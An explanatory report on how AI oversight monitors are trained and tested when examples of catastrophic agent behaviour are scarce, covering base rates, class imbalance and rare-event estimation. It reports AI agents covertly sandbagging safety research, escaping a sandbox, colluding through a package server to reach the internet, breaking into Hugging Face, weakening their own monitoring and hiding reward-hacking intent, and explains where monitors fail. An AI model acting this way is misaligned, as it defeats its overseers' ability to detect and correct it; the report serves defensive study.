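# Rare catastrophic behaviours in the training data of AI oversight models

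## What an oversight model learns from, and why the worst cases are missing

An oversight model, or overseer, is an AI model that judges the outputs or actions of another AI model, the overseen model. Companies build overseers because their models now produce more text, code and computer commands than people can read. Many overseen models work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. Overseers learn from examples how to judge trajectories. There are few or no examples of the behaviour they most need to catch, such as an agent sabotaging its developer's work, but developers have to build overseers anyway.

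An overseer's verdict can be used to train the model it oversees. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a numerical reward determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. In the 2026 paper *Learning to Be Monitored*, the reward comes from a verifier that checks the outcome and a monitor, whose own parameters stay fixed, that judges the model's reasoning.

The verdict can also alert people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that at some AI companies, monitors review internal agents' transcripts after the fact, and human reviewers examine whatever the monitors flag. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now has monitors that page its staff for more urgent alerts, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For the most severe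 alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The same monitor can be used to catch misbehaviour and to train models against it, but the two uses interfere with each other. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model read the written reasoning of other models and caught them reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured goal without doing the intended task. When OpenAI penalised the reasoning that revealed this, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Using an overseer in training therefore also changes which examples the next overseer can learn from.

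### The forms of overseer and their training data

The easiest overseer to set up is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a model and a prompt. Their monitor reads a trajectory with the agent's private reasoning removed, writes an analysis, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They did not adjust the model's parameters, but they chose the prompt by comparing candidates on 2,000 trajectories written by language models. Half contained scheming, in which an agent appears to cooperate while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For the purposes of this report, those trajectories are training data, because a prompt can fit the quirks of its examples just as parameters can.

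A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled cases. Storf and colleagues borrow their method from one type, constitutional classifiers. To build one, developers write a plain-language specification of the behaviour (the "constitution"), have a capable model generate examples that fit it, and train the classifier on those examples.

An activation probe does not read text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest probe. It multiplies each vector *x* by a list of learned weights *w*, averages over the *n* tokens, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ:

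score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x* + *b* )

If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the probe flags the case. Training sets *w* and *b* and does not change the language model. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the usual training set at tens to hundreds of labelled examples, almost always synthetic, meaning someone produced them on purpose. Companies also combine these forms. The system OpenAI described in October 2026 screens much of its traffic with probes, passes suspicious cases to a language model, and sends the cases that model flags to an investigating agent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

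Setting the threshold requires separate data. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold, τ, on a validation set that shares no prompts with the training or test sets. An overseer built this way needs separate dangerous examples for fitting it, setting its threshold and testing it. A developer who split twelve real examples evenly would have four for each purpose.

### Measuring an overseer

Suppose an overseer reads 1,010 trajectories, 10 of which contain dangerous behaviour (the positive examples), with these results:

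| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the overseer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 8 of 58, or about 14%, and it falls as dangerous cases get rarer.

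All three figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not, because it measures only how well the scores rank the cases. Pairing each of the 10 dangerous trajectories with each of the 1,000 harmless ones gives 10,000 pairs. Ignoring ties, AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the dangerous trajectory has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an activation monitor that reached an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using agents, but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. This can happen when every dangerous case scores above 92% of the harmless ones but below the other 8%. AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of the harmless cases misses every dangerous one. Some researchers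 therefore use partial AUROC, which covers only the low false positive rates at which a monitor has to work. Storf and colleagues include only rates below 20%.

### Why dangerous examples are scarce

The simplest reason the worst cases are missing is that they seldom occur. In late 2026 OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. The company searched its internal logs for cases where the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to do this, and found them in 0.25% of tasks related to safety research, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). At that rate, a thousand such tasks yield two or three examples. When rarity is the only problem, collecting logs for longer helps.

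Safety training also removes examples, starting with the recognisable ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give successful training as one reason a developer might have thousands of good examples and a handful of bad ones. They worry more about a second reason, that the model is deceptive and misbehaves only rarely, or only when it expects to get away with it. A developer may be unable to tell from the data alone which reason applies. Marcus Williams, a researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, sees the Astra case as an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms.

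Some behaviour appears only under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work for very long periods, that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) so that it could post a result on a public website. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The Hugging Face break-in was similar. The evaluation behind it contained 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A collection of trajectories from ordinary, solvable tasks, however large, would probably have contained little of this behaviour.

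Concealment does more damage than rarity because it makes the labels wrong. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the Astra sessions in which staff first noticed the problem. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. Until somebody notices the problem, such a session counts as a harmless example in the logs, and an overseer trained on those logs learns to let the behaviour pass. Human labels can also miss concealed cases. GovAI observes that OpenAI's monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable if employees catch only the obvious cases.

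Finally, a developer cannot allow some failures to happen just to collect data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failures "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment" alongside those too rare to show up. The company adds that when safeguards block an action, they limit what it can learn about how the model would have behaved without them.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) modelled this last difficulty formally. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Machine learning systems normally improve by making errors, but here even one error is unacceptable. In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. During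 training, but not once the agent is in use, the designers can ask an oracle whether a transcript is catastrophic. They can submit invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations it faced were plausible.

If the designers could question the oracle without limit, they could search every possible environment for one in which the agent produces a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found no more. This process ends if the learner is competent, but the search is exponentially large. Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second model plays the environment and earns a reward for each catastrophe it provokes. The hope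 is that the real world will not provoke any catastrophe that this adversary cannot. Christiano did not think the method could work on its own.

The scheme gives the agent the examples it is missing, but it assumes a judge who can already recognise them. Christiano wrote that this judge may be a person for weak systems, but that for powerful ones, whose catastrophic actions may look inoffensive, it should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. Today's oversight models are attempts to build the AI part of that team, and they have to learn from data that lacks the same examples.

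### What the builders of an overseer have to work with

People who train overseers sometimes have a few real examples. In October 2026 OpenAI published two cases in which coding agents weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour while doing ordinary engineering work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). Anyone who trains an overseer on these cases has two positive trajectories and an almost unlimited number of normal ones.

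In other cases they have no real example but can describe what one would look like. For example, an agent asked to add a storage area to a company's cloud account could also insert a backdoor with administrator rights. Storf and colleagues use this scenario in their tests, and they built their monitors without any real-world examples of scheming. A written description is enough for a language model to write such trajectories, or for an agent to act one out when instructed.

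The hardest case for an oversight model is a behaviour that nobody has described. On May 12, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note in Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Many of the agents in these runs had no permitted way to communicate, but they found and answered each other's notes, and came to use the server as a message board for sharing methods of reaching the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a resulting outage in July did not know that the board existed. The incident illustrates how a failure can take a form that nobody has listed, but it does not show an overseer failing for lack of training data. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations behind the break-in, and they flagged the activity well when the company later ran them on the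 records. How new the behaviour was also depends on how broadly one describes it, since "AI agents colluding" was a familiar worry long before 2026 but "agents from separate runs trading exploits through a package server" was not.

Once somebody has found a new kind of failure, developers can describe it and use it to improve their monitors. After the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to raise its monitor's recall on the behaviours involved. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that looks for distinctive patterns in agents' actions without any labelled misbehaviour. The tool exposed a flaw in a coding benchmark that let agents recover the correct code from the project's version history. In a separate test, adding examples found by the tool to the prompts of weaker monitors raised their AUROC by up to 6.5 percentage points. All of this requires the failure to have happened at least once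 where a developer could look. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably come to light only when models meet the full range of real use. If such a failure is a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, discovering it then is too late.

A shortage of positive examples causes separate problems in training and testing. An overseer trained on three positive examples may learn to detect an accidental feature that they share. If the test set has four, measured recall can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one positive example, and used no validation set for their main results because a developer with so few examples could not spare any. They could still test the probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because they studied spam and dishonest answers, which are easy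 to collect. For a truly rare behaviour, there would be too few examples to tell whether an overseer worked.

Developers therefore construct their tests. Sheahan mixed real conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and made problem cases more common than they are in real use. OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors on artificial transcripts of attacks. GovAI cautions that the detection rates from those tests are informative only if the artificial attacks resemble real ones, and there are no real examples to compare them with if the behaviour has never occurred.

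## The statistics of learning and testing with very few dangerous examples

An overseer can do well on a constructed test and still be useless as an alarm, because constructed tests usually contain a far larger share of dangerous cases than real use does. Anyone who runs an overseer needs to know the share in real use, called the base rate, to work out how many false alarms to expect for each true one and how much to trust a high score.

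### How the base rate limits precision

Suppose an overseer reads *N* trajectories, of which a share *p* are dangerous. With recall *R* it raises *N*·*p*·*R* true alarms, and with false positive rate *F* it raises *N*·(1 − *p*)·*F* false ones. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so *N* cancels:

precision = *p*·*R* / ( *p*·*R* + (1 − *p*)·*F* )

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) applies this formula to events such as cardiac arrests in hospital. Precision approaches zero as *p* does, unless *F* is extremely small. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this problem. If 1% of patients have a cardiac arrest, a classifier that never predicts one is 99% accurate.

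Catastrophic behaviour by AI models could be much rarer than that. If 10 in a million trajectories were dangerous, an overseer with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.09%. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 800 hours. Raising recall to 100% would add only one true alarm, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. With recall at 90%, true and false alarms would be equally common only if the false positive rate were about 9 in a million.

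Staged systems, like the one OpenAI described in October 2026, can reduce the load. If a second overseer with the same recall and false positive rate reads everything the first one flags, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. But this assumes the two make unrelated mistakes. If the first overseer mistakes a harmless trajectory, such as an authorised security test, for an attack, the second often will too.

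### Why AUROC can look acceptable when precision is poor

AUROC compares dangerous and harmless cases in pairs, so it stays the same however rare the dangerous ones are. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, does change with rarity. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the share of dangerous examples.

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) report both measures for a simple jailbreak detector that scored outputs by the words in them. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. On outputs from Gemma, a model with relatively strong safety training, about 2% of cases were positive. The detector's AUROC was 0.670, but its precision-recall area was only 0.051. That is about two and a half times what guessing would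 score, but on average about 95% of the outputs it flagged would be harmless.

On the weaker model distilgpt2, the same kind of detector had a similar AUROC, 0.702, and a much larger precision-recall area, 0.180. Luo and Gowda counted 16 successful jailbreaks on distilgpt2 and only 4 on Gemma. If both models answered the same prompts, positives were a quarter as common on Gemma, which would explain most of the difference in area even if the detector ranked responses equally well on both models. Four positives are too few to measure either AUROC or precision-recall area well, since each one accounts for a quarter of the AUROC.

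*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) illustrates the same effect with artificial data containing one positive for every 100 negatives. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, looks excellent, but the precision-recall curve for the same scores shows that the classifier would be impractical for many security uses.

### What class imbalance does to training

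A classifier usually learns by reducing its average loss. If it assigns a trajectory a probability *q* of being dangerous, the standard loss is −ln *q* when the trajectory is dangerous and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is harmless. At the start of training, when every output is near 0.5, each case adds about 0.69 to the total loss. Ten dangerous cases in a million therefore make up 0.001% of the total, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower every score. An overseer that outputs 0.00001 for every trajectory has an average loss of about 0.000125, although it cannot tell dangerous trajectories from harmless ones.

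By then the dangerous cases account for about 92% of the remaining loss, but if a developer updates the overseer on batches of 100 trajectories, only about one batch in a thousand will contain a dangerous trajectory.

Developers can change the balance in several ways. Class weights multiply the loss on each dangerous case, and a weight of 99,999 would make the ten dangerous cases count as much as all the harmless ones together. Resampling has a similar effect, by repeating dangerous cases or discarding harmless ones. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of cases the overseer already gets right. It multiplies each loss by (1 − *c*)^γ, where *c* is the probability the overseer gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, a case with *c* = 0.99 keeps one ten-thousandth of its loss, and a case with *c* = 0.5 keeps a quarter.

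None of these methods adds information about kinds of danger missing from the examples. They compute the loss only from the overseer's scores on the training cases, so two overseers with identical scores have identical losses under every weighting, even if only one would catch an unseen variant. If all ten positives show an agent inserting a backdoor into a cloud account, a weight of 99,999 strengthens the overseer's response to backdoors and to anything else the ten share. Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that learns to recognise a range of network addresses because most attacks in its data came from one region. Heavy weights also magnify the damage from a wrong label.

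Discarding harmless cases can at least save effort. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied this for logistic regression, which has the same form as the simple activation probe. The information a case provides about the weights is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is its probability of being positive. Other things being equal, a case with π = 0.1 provides about 9,000 times as much information as one with π = 0.00001. Positives tend to have higher π, so an additional positive usually provides more information than an additional negative.

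King and Zeng's data covered 303,814 pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They conclude that researchers would lose little by dropping nearly all of the peaceful pairs. When negatives are expensive to collect, they advise gathering every available positive and seldom more than two to five times as many negatives. That ratio is for estimating the weights. A developer needs far more harmless cases to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 9 in a million, because the threshold depends on the few harmless cases that score highest.

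Having few positives also makes the estimated probabilities of danger too low. The lowest-scoring case in a small sample of dangerous trajectories will usually score higher than the lowest-scoring ones in real use, so the fitted boundary sits too far towards the dangerous side. In a simplified model with one feature, King and Zeng's formula puts the error in the constant *b* at about −0.5 divided by the number of positives. The estimated odds of danger are therefore about 5% too low with 10 positives and about 22% too low with 2. Adding more harmless cases does not reduce this error. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) makes the same point about absolute numbers: 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, but 200 among 10,000 may be enough.

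Class weights can lose their effect in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases gave similar results.

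This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In the simplest case, where a linear classifier separates the two classes, continued training moves the boundary to the position furthest from the nearest examples on each side, whatever the class weights. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, but the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty. Activation probes have the same problem. A probe that reads thousands of numbers per token can separate almost any few hundred examples, so changing the class weights without checking the regularisation may have little effect.

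### Correcting scores for the real base rate

Training on balanced data makes an overseer's scores look like probabilities, but they are probabilities for a world in which half of all trajectories are dangerous. King and Zeng give a correction. If the real base rate is τ and the share of positives in the training data is *y*, the developer subtracts the following amount from the constant *b*:

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) · (*y*/(1 − *y*)) ]

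For balanced data, *y*/(1 − *y*) is 1, so the correction multiplies the odds of danger by τ/(1 − τ). An output of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the corrected odds are 99/99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. The output would have to reach 0.99999 for the corrected probability that the trajectory is dangerous to be 50%.

The correction lowers every score without changing their order, so AUROC and the recall at each false positive rate stay the same. The correction is useful for decisions such as whether an alarm justifies stopping an agent or only a second look. It also requires a value for τ, which nobody knows for a hidden behaviour. At rates this low, an estimate of τ that is ten times too high makes the corrected probability about ten times too high.

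The positives must also be a random sample of the real ones, or all of them. King and Zeng give the example of a study that breaks this condition by comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random selection of people without the disease. The patients also differ from the others in having sought care and taken the right tests, so a model may learn to predict who goes to hospital. Synthetic examples carry a similar risk. If a language model writes the dangerous trajectories while the harmless ones come from real logs, a classifier can learn to recognise the language model's writing, and adjusting for the base rate does not correct this.

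One of King and Zeng's remedies is to choose the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy. For an overseer, this would mean having the language model that wrote the dangerous trajectories write the harmless ones too. The comparison would then be fair, but its results would hold only for trajectories of that kind.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

If an overseer's true recall is *r*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent dangerous cases is *r*ⁿ. To claim a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a developer needs a test that an overseer with lower recall would pass less than 5% of the time. The smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05 is 59, so the overseer has to catch 59 of 59. A claim of 99% recall takes 299 of 299. Allowing for a single miss makes the test considerably longer:

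| Recall to be claimed | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The same calculation gives only weak lower bounds for small tests. An overseer that catches 4 of 4 dangerous cases has a recall of at least 47%, at the same level of confidence, and one that catches 10 of 10 has a recall of at least 74%. At a base rate of 10 in a million, a developer would have to read about 5.9 million trajectories, and label them all correctly, to find 59 natural cases. Cases found because the overseer flagged them do not count, since the overseer has already caught them.

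A language model can write 299 dangerous trajectories in an afternoon, but they will not be independent if they are variations on a few scenarios. When *m* cases share a scenario and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, *n* cases carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 300 trajectories spread evenly over 10 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 19 independent ones. The test result also applies only to the population the test cases come from, and a new kind of failure may lie outside it.

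Verifying a low false positive rate also requires a large sample, though harmless cases are easier to get than dangerous ones. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 9 in a million, an overseer would have to raise no false alarms on about 333,000 independent harmless trajectories.

### Extrapolating recall to very low false positive rates

A developer who has only 10,000 harmless trajectories cannot directly measure a false positive rate of 9 in a million. One alternative is to fit curves to the scores and read off what happens further out. Suppose the scores of harmless trajectories follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those of dangerous trajectories follow another with the same spread, whose centre is *d* standard deviations higher. If the threshold lies *z* standard deviations above the harmless centre, then

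recall = Φ(*d* − *z*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its centre.

With *d* = 4, AUROC is 0.998. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at *z* = 2.33 and gives a recall of 95%. A false positive rate of 9 in a million puts it at *z* = 4.29, and recall drops to 39%. So even when the curves are right, an overseer that looks nearly perfect in an ordinary test may miss most dangerous cases at the threshold it needs in use.

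The curves may well be wrong near the threshold, even if they fit most of the data well. Suppose that one harmless trajectory in 10,000 is an authorised security test, and that these tests have the same distribution of scores as dangerous trajectories. A sample of 10,000 harmless trajectories would contain about one such test, too few to affect the fit. But at the threshold of 4.29, the false positive rate would be about 48 in a million instead of the predicted 9 in a million. To restore the predicted rate, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 5.34, where recall is only 9%.

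Similarly, four or ten dangerous scores are too few to establish the shape or spread of their distribution. Real traffic may also differ from the test data. Arp and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen from a test curve can be hard to reproduce in practice because real network traffic is so diverse.

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a related extrapolation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model scores each possible next token, and in their set-up it outputs the one with the highest score. For a token that the model almost never outputs, they measured how far its score fell below the highest score, fitted a normal curve to these gaps using their mean and standard deviation, and used the curve's tail to estimate how often the model would output the token. The estimates were barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The true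 probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so an overseer that has to work at 9 in a million would depend on a similarly remote part of the curve.

### Estimating the probability of an output nobody has seen

False-alarm calculations assume a known base rate, but a catastrophic behaviour may never have been observed. Seeing none in a million independent trajectories shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. Researchers have tried to improve on this with methods engineers and physicists use for rare events.

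In importance sampling, the researcher samples from an altered version of the model that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful output *x* counts for *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one. Harmless outputs count for zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's probability of producing a harmful output. If the original model produces a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts and the altered model once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth.

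Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to whole answers. They first show why a single answer per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. To make harmful answers more common, they push the model towards unsafe behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They keep the altered model close to the original, for example by switching back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

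The estimates also depend heavily on wording. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of harm of 5 in a trillion, but a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the base rate in use, which depends on everything that users and other systems send to the model.

Wu and Hilton instead varied the inputs, estimating how often a random input made a small language model output a particular token. They checked their estimates against more than four billion samples. They let each method use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that make the token more likely, did best. The second-best method did not search for such inputs. It split the model's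 final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and recombined *n* observed pairs into *n*² artificial ones.

Importance sampling fails when the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that yields a chosen output. A search would fail, but the probability of each output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. A search could fail in much the same way on an overseen model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger.

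Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no example and returns an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their own method estimates the probability in stages. For instance, a probability of one in a million can be the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten, which is high enough to measure. Their method is often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, though it relies on a fitted model of normal activations. When underestimates are much worse, as they may be for a catastrophe, the recombination method can do better because it tends to overestimate.

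Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also move towards the rare region gradually. They estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their method repeatedly cuts a story off and has the model write a new continuation. It favours continuations that raise a score for reading difficulty, then corrects for this preference. It reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with about as many generated tokens. The distributions were strongly non-normal, which is further evidence against extrapolating from a bell curve. The method depends on a measure that rises smoothly on the way to the rare event. Reading difficulty does, but whether an agent has copied itself to another computer is closer to yes or no. Dorman and colleagues say that in such cases researchers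 have to construct a smooth substitute that correlates well with the property of interest.

Extreme-value extrapolation uses a small test to forecast a model's worst behaviour at the scale of real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model responds to each test query with the unwanted behaviour, then use only the ten highest values. According to extreme-value theory, the top of such a distribution should take one of a few standard shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume a shape for which −ln of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

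Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A curve fitted to all the queries instead of the top ten underestimated it 72% of the time.

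These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and users put models to new uses. Their longest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, whereas a company may test thousands of queries and then serve billions. A line fitted to ten values is also noisy, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the standard shape applies.

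Importance sampling produces examples of the rare output that a developer can use to train an overseer, whereas extrapolation produces only an estimate of the output's probability. Both kinds of method need a rule or a judge that recognises the output, which is easy for a single token and much harder for covert sabotage. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that their judge does not detect. The estimated probability would leave out any such harm, however many samples the developer drew.

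## Theoretical limits on preparing for a failure of an unseen kind

If a judge misses some kind of harm, training it on more data of the kinds already collected may not help, because two judges can agree on every training case and still disagree about a new kind of failure.

### Why training cases leave new kinds open

Suppose a developer trains an overseer on 1,000 trajectories. In 990 of them an agent does ordinary work. In the other 10 it copies customer records to an outside server and then deletes the logs. Two simple rules fit these cases perfectly, but they disagree on two kinds of trajectory that are absent from the training set:

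| Kind of trajectory | In training | Correct verdict | Rule A: flag sending data outside | Rule B: flag deleting logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 990 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Theft of records, logs deleted | 10 | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Sabotage of a test, logs deleted | 0 | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous |
| Approved off-site backup | 0 | Harmless | Dangerous | Harmless |

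Rule B happens to be right about both new kinds and rule A wrong about both, but the training data give no reason to prefer rule B. Both rules would fit a million more trajectories of the first two kinds equally well. Rule B would raise constant false alarms at a company whose agents clear old logs every night.

With more features, many more rules fit the training cases. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. If the training cases cover 100 of these combinations, a rule can classify the other 924 in any way, so 2⁹²⁴ rules have no training error. For any uncovered combination, half of those rules raise an alarm. A rule with no training error can therefore have any error rate from 0 to 100% on the uncovered combinations. The usual guarantees in machine learning avoid this problem by assuming that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases, but this assumption is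 false for a new kind of failure.

A trained overseer still gives some verdict on every new kind of case, so something other than the training cases must determine it, often an assumption built into the training method. Suppose the developer fits a probe to equal numbers of thefts and ordinary trajectories, using only the two features in the table and an L2 penalty on the weights. The penalty is smallest when both features get the same weight, so a trajectory with only one of them scores exactly 0.5. A different penalty could give a different score from the same data.

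A written rule can also determine how the overseer judges an unseen kind of failure. "Flag any attempt to hide actions from the developer" covers the sabotaged test because its writer was thinking about concealment in general. The overseer may also have learned something about sabotage from earlier training on other data. Any of these can be wrong about a particular new kind of failure, and nobody can tell from the training cases whether they are.

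### Estimating how often the next failure will be new

A developer who cannot tell what the next new kind of failure will be can still estimate how often new kinds appear. Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents and sorted them by kind, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is the number of these singletons divided by the number of incidents:

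12 / 40 = 30%

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the Enigma cipher. It works because, if the 40 incidents are put in a random order, the last one is of a new kind only if it is the only incident of its kind, and the chance of that is 12 in 40. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

With 40 incidents, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that for large samples the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.62/*n*, where *n* is the number of incidents. For 40 incidents, that suggests a typical error of up to about 12 percentage points. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin that holds with 95% confidence for every distribution, but for 40 incidents that margin is 83 percentage points either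 way, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 incidents.

The chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is even harder to estimate when it is very small. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate this chance to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every distribution. If every kind of failure among the 40 incidents had occurred at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, whether the true chance was 1% or one in a million.

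Software testers already use Good–Turing estimation. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. If no error has appeared so far, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that some input the fuzzer can generate would still cause one.

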